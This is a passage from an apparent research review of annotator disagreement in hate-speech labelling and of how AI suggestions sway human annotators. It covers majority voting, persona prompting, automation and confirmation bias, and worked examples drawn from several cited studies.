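Suppose in 100 comparisons the labels match 70 times, and the group sees more hate 24 times and less hate 6 times. Prevalence is 0.30 and intensity is (24 − 6) / 30 = 0.6. If the group had seen more hate 15 times and less hate 15 times, prevalence would still be 0.30 but intensity would be 0, because neither side would be consistently stricter.

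Of 1,950 pairings, 900 (46%) showed a statistically significant difference, though the threshold was fairly lenient. Older annotators tended to see more hate than younger ones, and religious annotators more than atheists. In 16 of the 29 groups tested, members labelled posts about their own group significantly differently from outsiders. But members of six of those groups saw less hate than outsiders did, so people were not reliably more sensitive to attacks on their own group. Most of the differences were mild.

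Other recent research also finds that whether outsiders rate posts as more or less toxic than insiders do depends on the group targeted. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders rated posts about Asian people as less toxic than Asian annotators did, but they rated posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), which is about reclaimed slurs, argues that even comparing insiders with outsiders is too crude, because members of one community disagree about who may use such words.

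These differences are widespread, but they affect the label of only a minority of posts. In *From Self to Other*, Piot and Parapar (2026) reanalysed the data that Giorgi and colleagues used, dropping the "unsure" answers and comparing the majority label in each group. Agreement (kappa) was about 0.65 between men and women and between Christians and atheists, 0.76 between white and Black annotators, and 0.81 between liberals and conservatives, although this last figure rests on only 96 posts. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) found that demographics and unexplained error together made up 8% of the variation in sexism labels, and that the tweets themselves accounted for most of the rest.

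The link between annotators' identity and their labels is easier to detect where annotators are sharply divided. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) linked polarised toxicity labels to annotators' ethnicity in all but one of the datasets it tested.

### How a majority vote erases a minority

A modest difference between groups of annotators can disappear when a team combines their votes. Suppose five annotators, A to E, label five posts about a minority group as hateful (H) or not hateful (N). D and E belong to that minority group.

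| Post | A | B | C | D | E | Majority label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | N | N | N | H | H | N |
| 2 | N | N | N | H | H | N |
| 3 | H | H | H | H | H | H |
| 4 | N | N | N | H | H | N |
| 5 | N | N | N | N | N | N |

D and E agree on every post and label four of the five hateful. Only one post has the gold label "hateful", and the gold labels would be the same if D and E had not taken part. A classifier that reproduced the gold labels would score 100%, but its labels would differ from theirs on three of the five posts.

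Recruiting more annotators per item makes a minority group's judgement less likely to win a majority vote, unless it also raises the group's share of annotators. If a group makes up 20% of the annotators and everyone else disagrees with it, random assignment gives it a majority among five annotators about 6% of the time and among 15 about 0.4% of the time.

The majority can also impose hate labels that the minority rejects. If D and E consider a reclaimed word harmless and the other three don't, the gold label for D and E's own jokes using that word will be "hateful".

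It is hard to say how often this happens in real datasets. *Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?* (Piot, Otero and colleagues, 2025) counts the unanimous posts in three hate-speech datasets with three annotators per post. Its counts imply that annotators disagreed on about 30% of posts in each of the two English datasets and 13% in the Spanish one. Some of the dissenters will have misread the post or clicked the wrong button. Checking whether the others had something in common requires information about them, but *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, found that 78 datasets, more than half of those surveyed, report no annotator demographics. At least 48 of the surveyed datasets used a simple majority to decide the gold label.

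### Bias and perspective

Researchers call many of these differences "bias". Sap and colleagues say they use the word both for variation between annotators and for harms such as over-labelling African American English as toxic. It helps to distinguish these two meanings.

A label is biased relative to a written rule when something about the annotator makes it differ from what the rule requires. Suppose the rule covers only posts that attack people for their ethnicity, and an annotator marks a joke about trainers as hateful because it is written in African American English (AAE). The label is wrong under the rule, and clearer instructions or better training might prevent the error.

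A set of labels is unrepresentative when it doesn't match the views of the population it is supposed to describe. If 30% of men and 50% of women find a post hateful, the figure for a population split evenly between them is 40%, but a pool of annotators that is 80% male will produce about 34%. Training the annotators would not correct this, because they have all answered honestly. The team would need to recruit more women or give their answers more weight.

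Neither complaint implies that a label is false in any further sense. Most users may reject a label that follows the rule perfectly and prefer one that breaks it. Giorgi and colleagues write of groups "overestimating" hate, but their method has no correct answer to compare the groups' labels with. If older annotators see more hate than younger ones do, the data don't show whether the older group overestimates it or the younger group underestimates it.

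### Keeping disagreement or enforcing one standard

The simplest reason to keep individual votes is that a team can't recover them from a majority label. Sap and colleagues consider averaging or majority voting inadequate for toxicity, and suggest modelling the variation in labels and collecting annotators' attitudes along with their ratings. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* describes a growing view among researchers that disagreement on subjective tasks is information rather than noise.

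A dataset that keeps every perspective also keeps those of annotators with strongly racist beliefs, and someone still has to decide how much their votes should count. Sap and colleagues want technology to shift power towards the people whom hateful posts target. That may be the right choice, but it is a political one that can't be derived from the distribution of labels.

The case for a single standard is that moderators must either leave a post up or take it down, users need to know the rule in advance, and two people who write the same thing should get the same result whoever reviews it. Prescriptive annotation serves that purpose, and *Web(er) of Hate* accepts that a single gold label is appropriate for it. But annotators' own views can still affect their labels when they have a written rule. Sap and colleagues cite earlier research that found bias against AAE even in datasets whose annotators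 had detailed definitions.

The two positions conflict less than they seem. A platform can store all the votes and still enforce one decision, for example by removing any post that at least 40% of annotators consider hateful. Users can then argue about the threshold, or about who the annotators should be. But a team that wants both rule-based labels and a record of opinion has to ask annotators two questions and pay for the extra work.

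### Whose views a model's labels resemble

When a model labels posts on its own, its labels may also match some people's judgements better than others'. Sap and colleagues gave an early example using Perspective API, a widely used commercial toxicity detector. For anti-Black posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who held more racist beliefs and at 0.17 with the ratings of the other annotators. The difference was just short of statistical significance, and the researchers called the analysis a pilot.

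Research on language models has reached conflicting conclusions. Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, had GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash label comments and emails from four datasets for toxicity, offensiveness or politeness. They checked how often each model agreed with individual annotators of different genders, races and levels of education. The estimated chance of agreement was between 46% and 55% for every group. The models agreed more with white annotators about offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-white annotators in one of the toxicity datasets. How much the annotators disagreed among themselves was by far the best predictor of whether a model would agree with an annotator. Brown and colleagues concluded that under-representing particular groups is not a substantial concern.

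Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, disagree. They tested 23 openly available models on offensiveness, politeness and intimacy, and compared the distribution of each model's answers on a five-point scale with that of each group of annotators. Most models were closer to white annotators than to Black or Asian ones. On a similarity score from 0 to 1, models trained to follow instructions scored an average of 0.047 higher with white annotators than with Black annotators, equivalent to moving an extra 19% of a model's answers by one step on the five-point scale. The gaps shrank when the researchers adjusted for having fewer Black annotators per text, but the order of the groups mostly held.

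The two papers' results agree more than their conclusions suggest. Their offensiveness and politeness data come from the same collection, and on those tasks both teams found that models' labels were closer to those of white annotators. The later study did not include the toxicity dataset on which Brown and colleagues found the opposite. Both teams found small gaps, but Brown and colleagues stress the size, while Occhipinti and colleagues stress how many models lean the same way. The second point matters more for a team labelling a million posts with one model, because a small lean that applies to every label doesn't average out. Still, the results cover only a few English datasets, and none of the models is close to the best available in late 2026.

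A model that resembles one group slightly more than another may still be a poor annotator. Piot and colleagues asked three small models whether posts were hate speech, without giving them a definition. The best model reached a kappa of only about 0.3 with the human majority, and the other two were close to 0.

### Asking a model to play a demographic role

One proposed remedy is to give the model a persona, such as "a Black woman with a college degree", and have it label as that person would. Giorgi and colleagues gave a model called Solar the profile of every annotator in their data and had it label the same posts. The personas' labels differed significantly from the rest in only 65 of the 1,950 pairings of annotator and target, compared with 900 for people's labels. In the 36 pairings where both people and personas differed, the direction and strength of the human and model differences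 were almost uncorrelated (a correlation of −0.1).

Solar's personas were too similar, but other models make personas too different. Piot and Parapar found that Llama 3.1's Christian and atheist personas agreed with each other no better than chance, although real Christians and atheists mostly agree. Another model, Nemo, matched people well on religion but greatly exaggerated the gap between liberals and conservatives.

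Occhipinti and colleagues found that personas can make a model less representative of the group it is imitating. Black annotators rated comments as slightly more offensive than average, by 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1. A Black persona raised instruction-trained models' ratings by 0.080, about one and a half times as much. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet a female persona raised the models' ratings by 0.039. These increases mostly moved the models further from the human ratings, so their offensiveness ratings matched those of Black annotators and women better with no persona. Personas did bring versions of the same models without instruction training slightly closer to every group. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) also found that personas failed to match their real counterparts, and that models tended to flag too much content as harmful with or without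 them.

### Estimating a group's average opinion

A model can estimate what share of a group would find a post toxic instead of answering as if it were a member. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that models can do this better than individual annotators. They used 120 comments, each rated by at least 50 people from the relevant gender group, and treated the share who answered "toxic" as the correct figure. A single model estimate for women was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own answers.

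The reason is mostly statistical. If 60% of women find a comment toxic, one woman's answer counts as either 0% or 100%, which is a poor estimate of 60% however sincere she is. The expected squared error from averaging k women chosen at random is

0.6 × 0.4 / k

With four women this is 0.06, or a typical error of about 24 percentage points, so a model that is consistently off by 20 points would beat them. Such a result reflects the weakness of small samples as much as the strength of models. But small samples are common, since many hate-speech datasets have only three annotators per post. Adding more women keeps reducing the error, whereas asking the same model again helps little because it repeats much the same mistake.

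This doesn't contradict the poor results for personas, since a group's average opinion is easier to predict than the full range of its opinions. An average also omits how much the group's members disagree. In one example from Occhipinti and colleagues, four men and four women rated a comment equally offensive on average, but the men's ratings clustered near the middle, while two of the women found it completely inoffensive and one found it very offensive.

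The advantage also weakens for some of the groups whose views majority voting is most likely to erase. On a second dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, the model's error grew as the groups became more specific and was generally larger for less common racial groups. People were better than most models at identifying which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently. Amin and colleagues add that when the stakes are high, the people affected may have a claim to be asked directly, even if a model could estimate their answer more accurately.

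## AI assistance when there is a right answer

When a task has a right answer, researchers can plant a wrong suggestion and count how many annotators accept it. The effect of a suggestion is harder to isolate in hate-speech labelling, because people's labels vary even without AI. Experiments with planted errors also test whether people correct the AI's mistakes, as the argument that objective tasks are safer to assist assumes. The results vary widely. Clinicians in one study changed most of the wrong labels they saw, while radiologists in another misread most of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

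### Undercorrection and overcorrection

An annotator who checks a model's suggestions can make two kinds of mistake. Beck and colleagues call it undercorrection when the annotator accepts a wrong suggestion and overcorrection when the annotator rejects a correct one. They measure each as a rate:

undercorrection = wrong suggestions accepted / all wrong suggestions

overcorrection = correct suggestions rejected / all correct suggestions

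Say a model copies 100 emissions figures from company reports and gets 80 right. An annotator accepts 8 of the 20 wrong figures and rejects 4 of the 80 correct ones. Undercorrection is 8/20, or 40%, and overcorrection is 4/80, or 5%. The annotator has judged 88 of the 100 suggestions properly. In general,

accuracy = 1 − (share of suggestions that are wrong × undercorrection) − (share that are correct × overcorrection)

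so the better the model is, the more overcorrection matters and the less undercorrection does. Someone who accepts everything never overcorrects, and with this model would score 80% without opening a single report.

Undercorrection doesn't by itself show over-reliance, because an annotator who accepts a wrong figure might have copied the same wrong figure unaided. Only a comparison with unaided work shows whether the suggestion did harm. Both rates also leave out anything the model failed to mark, which is a serious gap when the annotator's job includes finding things in a text.

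### Why people accept wrong suggestions

Survey organisations met this problem long ago in dependent verification, where a second person checks a piece of work while looking at the first person's answer. *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations* (Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues, 2012) reports experiments in which checkers missed at least half of the errors in how survey answers had been sorted into categories. Independent verification, where the checker can't see the first answer, finds more errors, but it costs more and has errors of its own.

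Anchoring, the pull of an answer seen first, is one reason an annotator could miss a model's error. Suppose the correct emissions figure is 48,200 tonnes, but the model suggests 51,700, the figure for the previous year. An annotator working alone has to find the right row and year, but one who has seen the suggestion may look for 51,700, find it in the table and stop without checking the year.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion and give too little weight to contrary information. It depends on the suggestion coming from a machine, whereas anchoring depends on the annotator seeing the suggestion before answering. A radiography experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, helps to separate the two because participants answered before they saw any AI feedback. Their accuracy then rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell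 by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among students). Anchoring on the AI's answer can't explain these falls, since participants had already given their own answers.

Beck and colleagues adapt four further explanations from Lyberg and colleagues. People try to save effort, and accepting a suggestion usually takes less effort than rejecting one. They rely on mental shortcuts, such as judging a system by its first few answers. They are more willing to accept suggestions from a source they like or trust. They also expect a system's output to follow some logic, so they look for reasons behind wrong answers.

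There is some evidence for the last of these, though it sounds the most speculative. Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, had 18 clinicians, most of them senior medical students, mark the medical concepts in patient notes and match each one to a standard term. The vocabulary has more than 400,000 terms, and mistakes are easy to make. For example, "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis, mental status or medical student. For some of the clinicians, the software listed ten likely terms for each phrase they highlighted, and they could search for others.

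Levy and colleagues secretly deleted the right term from some of the software's lists for one group of clinicians. These clinicians searched further 82% of the time when the software had failed to find the right term by itself, but only 73% of the time when the researchers had deleted a term it would normally have found. They marked and labelled an average of 53% of the phrases with deleted terms correctly, against 76% for the other clinicians. Some chose a related but worse term, and others recorded that no suitable term existed. They had apparently worked out what the software was good at, and assumed that if an obvious term existed, it would be on the list.

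All these causes produce the same label, so the labels alone don't show which was at work. Offering annotators a bonus for accuracy could help distinguish two of them, since it should improve the labels if annotators are saving effort, but not if they sincerely believe the AI is right.

### An experiment with emissions figures

Beck and colleagues tested several of these predictions on 2,784 crowdworkers in the United States. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse-gas emissions from company reports. A sentence above each table gave the emissions of a certain type in a certain year "according to the AI", and the worker had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers wrote these suggestions themselves, without an AI, and copied the kinds of error that language models had made on similar tables.

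They randomly varied three things, and measured the effects on the last seven tables, where four suggestions were wrong and three were right.

| What varied between groups | Effect on the last seven tables |
| --- | --- |
| Workers who rejected a figure had to type in the right one, or didn't have to | The requirement led to fewer rejections, more undercorrection and less overcorrection. Accuracy was 68% with it and 66% without |
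| The first three suggestions were all wrong, or all right | No meaningful difference |
| The most accurate 10% would get a bonus of £0.75 on top of £1.95, or there was no bonus | No meaningful difference |

The first result fits the idea that people save effort, because workers rejected fewer figures when a rejection meant more typing. But this didn't lower accuracy, which was slightly higher before the researchers adjusted for the workers' characteristics and no different afterwards. The extra typing discouraged some mistaken rejections of correct figures, which helped accuracy. Beck and colleagues suggest that teams who want more corrections should have one group judge the suggestions and another supply the right values.

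An accuracy of 66% to 68% is unimpressive here because four of the seven suggestions were wrong, so a worker who rejected all of them would have scored 57%.

The null result for early errors is more surprising, since people are thought to form quick and lasting impressions of a system. Workers who had just seen three wrong suggestions were no more suspicious of the fourth than workers who had seen three right ones. They may have arrived with firm opinions about AI, or judged each table on its own. They spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 on each of the others.

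The bonus may have been too small or too unlikely for most workers to try for it. Or the workers may already have been doing their best and lacked the knowledge to do better.

The types of error they caught support that last explanation. They caught 82% of the planted errors in which the digits were wrong, and about 77% of those in which the figure came from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of those in which the figure was in the table but broke one of the task rules shown at the bottom of every screen, such as the rule that the figure must cover the whole company.

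Lack of knowledge, rather than automation bias, can explain the 31%. It can also explain why just 21% of workers correctly handled one of the suggestions for the phone maker BlackBerry. That suggestion was correct, but only someone familiar with two ways of accounting for purchased electricity would recognise why. The other workers rejected it, so they were not deferring to the AI. Beck and colleagues had no group working without suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many of the missed errors the suggestions caused.

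#### Attitudes to AI

A week before the task, some of the workers answered six questions about AI and automation in a seemingly unrelated survey. Those who viewed AI more favourably accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate overall. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. Beck and colleagues describe attitudes as the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic characteristics.

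This part of the study was observational, because researchers can't randomly assign people's attitudes to AI. Enthusiasts may differ from sceptics in other ways that affect accuracy, such as how closely they read. The researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent, but not for unmeasured differences. Only 1,230 of the 2,784 workers (44%) had taken the survey. The rest performed much like the more enthusiastic half of those who had.

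The sceptics' advantage also depends on how often the AI is wrong. In an invented example, a sceptic has 30% undercorrection and 30% overcorrection, and an enthusiast has 45% and 20%. If four in seven suggestions are wrong, as in this experiment, the sceptic is right 70% of the time and the enthusiast about 66%. If only one in ten is wrong, the sceptic is still right 70% of the time, but the enthusiast is right 77.5% of the time. Real people would probably adjust to a better model, but a team with a good model could still get worse labels if it recruited sceptics because of this result.

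### When looking it up doesn't help

Annotators in the emissions study had everything they needed on one screen. Many checking tasks require people to look elsewhere for evidence, which should make them rely less on the AI's suggestion. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Confirmation Bias* with 106 freelancers and 48 questions about surgery, contract law, the law of evidence and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and few participants could have known which was right.

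For each question, participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They then read an answer and explanation from GPT-4 and revised their estimate. They had been told that GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always, and it was right on 75% of the questions. After about 20 minutes of online research without using AI, they gave a final estimate. Half of them also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

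Participants were right about 74% of the time without the list and 73% with it, so the list made no clear difference. More troublingly, their confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after they did their research, even when the answer was wrong, which is when they most needed the research to help. The research still had some value, because their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones.

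Participants' accounts suggest how this happened. One who accepted a wrong answer had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI", and took that as support for it. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and confirming each one makes the conclusion seem more likely to be right. The lists may have made this worse, since experts judged only 39% of the points on them likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

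Paying extra for correct answers didn't solve the problem either. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the longer version of the paper, reports that 39 of the participants were offered $15 for every correct answer, on top of $17.50 for each question. Their confidence in wrong answers still rose.

Confirmation bias is one possible explanation, but some questions may also have been misleading, so that anyone who researched them would have moved towards the wrong answer, with or without AI. To rule this out, researchers would need to measure how confidence changes when people research the same questions alone. It was also reasonable to give GPT-4's answers a lot of weight, because they were right 75% of the time, while people's unaided guesses in an earlier experiment on the same subjects were right 55% of the time.

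The longer version does include ten people who worked without AI. They were right 73% of the time, about as often as everyone else, but their scores were much more spread out. Two got 88% and 90%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, and two others got 50% and 58%. With ten people this could be chance, but it is what one would expect if seeing the same GPT-4 answers drew people's scores towards GPT-4's own score of 75%.

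Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an influential 2022 experiment in which people who chatted with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's without really evaluating it. (Harder questions may also have led to longer conversations, which would produce the same pattern.) If they are right, the benefit of involving a person will shrink as models become able to answer the questions that the person can.

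### How large the effect is among professionals

As expected, professionals were harder to mislead than crowdworkers in one well-known experiment, but they were still misled too often. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with what they believed were suggestions from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

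| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps are far larger than those in the radiography experiment, where participants answered before seeing the AI's suggestions, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to attribute the difference to the order alone. The mammogram table also compares results for right and wrong suggestions, rather than for assisted and unassisted work, so part of each gap may come from right suggestions improving performance. As noted in the review, the system was simulated, so the figures can't be applied directly to everyday practice.

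Other studies found smaller effects or a clear net benefit. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked whether court cases met the requirements for a default judgment, a ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. They caught most of the AI's mistakes, and its correct recommendations fixed more errors than its wrong ones introduced. Reviewers with AI assistance generally did better than either reviewers or the AI alone.

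In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants who saw a model's two most likely answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. The paper treats this as over-reliance, but that term can mislead because there is no sign that following wrong advice made participants less accurate than they would have been alone. Compared with people working without help, they scored 17.4 percentage points higher on questions the model got right and 5.3 points higher on questions it got wrong, though the smaller difference could be due to chance. Participants would probably have missed the questions the model got wrong even without its help.

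The measurement of over-reliance also depends on the gold labels. When a gold label is wrong and the AI is right, an annotator who correctly agrees with the AI is counted as over-relying on it. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) reports that a panel of radiologists rechecked the labels of 50 medical images and disagreed with the original label on 28. Over-reliance was 15.6% against the original labels, 11.4% after the researchers excluded 23 ambiguous images, and 7.8% after they also corrected the remaining labels. About half of the apparent over-reliance therefore came from ambiguous or mislabelled images.

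### Where pre-annotation worked

The strongest evidence for pre-annotation comes from grammatical labelling. In *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2023) had four annotators label Czech sentences by linking each word to the word it depends on and naming the relation, such as subject or object. Each annotator labelled some texts from scratch and others that a parser, a program for analysing grammar, had already labelled. No annotator saw the same text twice.

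Without any other tools, annotators got both the link and the relation right for 95.0% of words with pre-annotation and 94.5% without it, a difference about the size of the margin of error. Annotating from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long. For a planned collection of two million words, Mikulová and colleagues estimated that pre-annotation, together with other checking tools, would save about 2,000 hours each time annotators went through the text.

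The study's gold labels were better protected than most against bias from the parser's suggestions. Two annotators labelled each text from scratch, two others started from the parser's output, and the people who wrote the guidelines settled every disagreement. A parser error could enter the gold labels without review only if both annotators who worked from scratch made the same mistake.

Conditions were favourable, though, because the parser had linked about 93% of words correctly in earlier tests and the annotators had detailed rules to work to. With only four annotators, the experiment might also have missed a small loss of quality. The annotators agreed more when they had the parser's output, with kappa for naming relations rising from 0.96 to 0.99. Mikulová and colleagues count this as a benefit, but if people agree more without being more accurate, they must be making more of their mistakes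 in the same places.

Results were more mixed in the second part of Levy and colleagues' study, where the software had already marked and labelled many of the concepts. Clinicians accepted correct suggestions more than 99% of the time, while people without suggestions found and labelled only 86% of the same concepts. When a suggested label was wrong, the typical clinician left it unchanged 17% of the time. Ten clinicians accepted "persistence", defined as mental perseverance, as the label for a persistent cough.

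They were worse at removing marks that should not have been there at all, such as one on the word "sister", and kept about a third of them. A flag showing that the software had low confidence in a label made no noticeable difference. Skill did not protect people either. One clinician who had been more accurate than average in the first part of the study accepted 58% of the wrong labels.

The most worrying effect of the suggestions was on concepts that the software had not marked. Clinicians with suggestions marked 58% of these, compared with 74% for those without. That comparison is weak because only three people worked without suggestions, but Levy and colleagues also compared the clinicians with themselves. Those who received suggestions marked an average of 12% fewer such concepts than in the first part of the study, when they had no suggestions, while the others marked 4% more. In exit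 surveys, all the clinicians with suggestions said the pre-marked concepts made it easier to find the rest.

Undercorrection and overcorrection don't capture this loss, because the software made no suggestion for the clinicians to accept or reject. Clinicians with suggestions still found slightly more concepts overall than those without, which might satisfy a hospital that only wanted the most complete list. The loss matters more to a team collecting labels to improve the software, because it needs people to find the concepts the software missed, and clinicians with suggestions were less likely to mark those.

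### Five annotators and one suggestion

A shared suggestion weakens the protection that a majority vote gives against individual mistakes, and a simple calculation shows by how much. Suppose there are two possible labels and five annotators who each choose the right one 70% of the time, independently of each other. If p is each annotator's chance of being right, the chance that at least three of the five are right is

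p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²

With p = 0.7, this is 83.7%.

Now give all five the same AI suggestion, which is right on 80% of items. When it is right, each annotator's accuracy rises to 90%, and the majority is right 99.1% of the time. When it is wrong, each annotator's accuracy falls to 40%, and the majority is right only 31.7% of the time. Overall, majority accuracy is

0.8 × 99.1% + 0.2 × 31.7% = 85.7%

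The average annotator's accuracy has improved by ten percentage points, from 70% to 80%, but the accuracy of the majority vote has improved by only two. The majority vote falls well short of the 94% accuracy that five independent annotators with 80% accuracy would reach, because the annotators all saw the same suggestion.

AI assistance also changes which items the majority gets wrong. With assistance, the majority is wrong on 14.3% of all items, including 13.7% where the AI was also wrong and 0.7% where it was right (figures are rounded). About 95% of the majority's errors are therefore on items the AI got wrong, compared with the 20% that would be on those items without assistance.

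Errors of this kind are harder to find. All five annotators now choose the wrong label on about 156 items in every 10,000, up from 24, and a team that rechecks only the items on which annotators disagree would miss them. Any two annotators also agree on 76% of items, up from 58%, which looks like an improvement in quality.

Adding annotators makes the comparison worse for the AI:

| Annotators per item | Majority accuracy without AI | With AI |
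| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 84.8% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 85.7% |
| 7 | 87.4% | 85.6% |
| 15 | 95.0% | 84.3% |

Without AI, accuracy rises towards 100% as more people label each item. With AI, it peaks and then falls towards 80%, the AI's own accuracy, because each person is only 40% accurate on items the AI gets wrong, and a large enough group will almost always choose the wrong label for those items. This AI therefore helps a lot when a team collects one label per item, but makes the results worse when it collects seven.

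These numbers assume that all the annotators are equally good and that their answers are independent, given whether the AI is right or wrong on an item. The accuracies of 90% and 40% are illustrative and don't come from any experiment. The least realistic assumption is that unaided annotators are as accurate on the items the AI gets wrong as on the rest. Nakamura and colleagues found that people and models tend to disagree about the same texts, so the AI's errors probably fall on harder items. If unaided annotators were 75% accurate where the AI is right and 50% accurate where it is wrong, they would still average 70%, but their majority would be right only 81.7% of the time. More than half of the majority's errors would be on items the AI also gets wrong, and assistance would look better by comparison.

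The majority does poorly mainly because annotators are right only 40% of the time when the AI is wrong. If they were right 60% of the time, the majority of five would be right on 93% of items, and adding more people would raise that further. A majority vote can therefore correct the AI's errors only where most annotators would catch them on their own. Beck and colleagues' workers caught wrong digits and wrong cells about 80% of the time, but broken rules only 31% of the time. Even the most experienced radiologists in the mammogram study caught just under half of the AI's errors. Within the same emissions dataset, collecting more votes could remove nearly all of the wrong digits and cells, but it would make a wrong majority almost certain where the AI had broken a rule.

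## AI assistance when several answers are defensible

When several labels are defensible, researchers can't count accepted errors the way Beck and colleagues did with the emissions figures. They can still show suggestions to only some annotators and compare the two groups' labels. A difference shows that the suggestions changed the labels, but not whether the labels got better or worse.

### Vaccine conversations in New York

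Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran this kind of experiment with transcripts of small-group conversations from 2022, in which New York residents talked about covid-19, the help they had received and how they decided whether to get vaccinated. Community workers had drawn up 20 labels. One, "basing decisions on data", covers anyone who mentions considering data, research or evidence when deciding about vaccination. Annotators read a quote of about 600 characters and ticked every label that applied. In a preliminary test without AI, their agreement was low to medium, depending on the label.

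Five crowdworkers labelled each of 200 quotes in each of four conditions, and nobody took part in more than one:

- The control group saw no suggestions.
- A second group saw GPT-4's labels in a list headed "Suggested tags".
- A third saw the same list headed "Suggested tags from AI".
- A fourth saw GPT-4's labels already highlighted among the options.

Schroeder and colleagues repeated the plain-list condition with suggestions from Llama 3.1, an openly available model. They also ran the control and plain-list conditions on 200 quotes from conversations in Boston, using a different set of 41 labels.

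Schroeder and colleagues report 350 annotators in the abstract of their conference paper but 410 in the abstract of their preprint. Both abstracts give about 7,000 annotations. Seven groups with 1,000 annotations each, at 20 per person, would need 350 people, so the other 60 may have replaced people who didn't finish.

The main measure was overlap, the share of GPT-4's labels for a quote that the crowd also chose. Overlap depends on how many of the five annotators have to choose a label before it counts as the crowd's choice.

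| Votes needed | Overlap without suggestions | Overlap with GPT-4's suggestions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of presenting the suggestions. Unanimous support was most common with highlighting, at 38%. At the usual threshold of three votes, the presentations differed by only six percentage points, so knowing that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference. This fits anchoring better than automation bias, though annotators who saw the plain list may have guessed that it came from an AI.

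Majority voting probably makes the change look bigger than it was for individual annotators. The average share of annotators who chose a suggested label equals the mean of the overlaps at thresholds of at least one, two, three, four and five votes. Schroeder and colleagues don't report the overlaps for one and two votes, but each must lie between the three-vote figure and 100%. The average annotator therefore chose between 30% and 54% of GPT-4's labels without seeing them, and between 65% and 78% after seeing them. That is a substantial increase of at least 11 points, but the majority figure rose by more than 40 points.

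The suggestions didn't save time. Annotators averaged 54 seconds per quote without suggestions and between 66 and 79 seconds with GPT-4's. Part of the extra time probably went on a question about how helpful the suggestions were, which only the assisted groups answered. Annotators with suggestions felt more confident in their answers, though, and thought they understood the task and the community better.

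### Scoring a model against labels it influenced

Scoring a model against human labels is circular if the people saw that model's suggestions first.

Schroeder and colleagues measured the effect with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's labels that are in the human reference, and recall is the share of the reference labels that the model also gave:

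F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-4's answers had an average F1 score of 0.47 across the 20 labels when compared with the control group's majority labels. The same answers averaged 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions in the plain list. Llama's score rose similarly, from 0.44 to 0.79. The change varied by label. GPT-4's score rose from 0.28 to 0.82 for trust in community organisations but stayed at 0.81 for discussion of life after the pandemic.

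"Basing decisions on data" shows how the score can rise so far. The control group's majority gave this label to 4 of the 200 quotes, and the group with the plain list gave it to 19. GPT-4's F1 score for the label rose from 0.36 to 0.81. Those figures imply that GPT-4 itself gave the label to 18 quotes. (An appendix to the paper lists 12, but then the second score could not have exceeded 0.77.)

| Human reference | Quotes with the label | GPT-4 agreed on | Precision | Recall | F1 |
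| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without suggestions | 4 | 4 | 4/18 = 22% | 4/4 = 100% | 0.36 |
| With suggestions | 19 | 15 | 15/18 = 83% | 15/19 = 79% | 0.81 |

GPT-4 appears to use the label far too often when judged against the first reference, but about as often as people do when judged against the second.

The change would also affect what a health department learned from the conversations. Of the three labels for personal motives, this one was by far the least common in the control group, with 4 quotes compared with 16 for getting back to normal and 21 for not wanting to catch the virus. In the assisted labels, it tied for second. An analyst using the control group's labels might conclude that research findings hardly mattered to these residents, while one using the assisted labels might recommend a campaign built around those findings.

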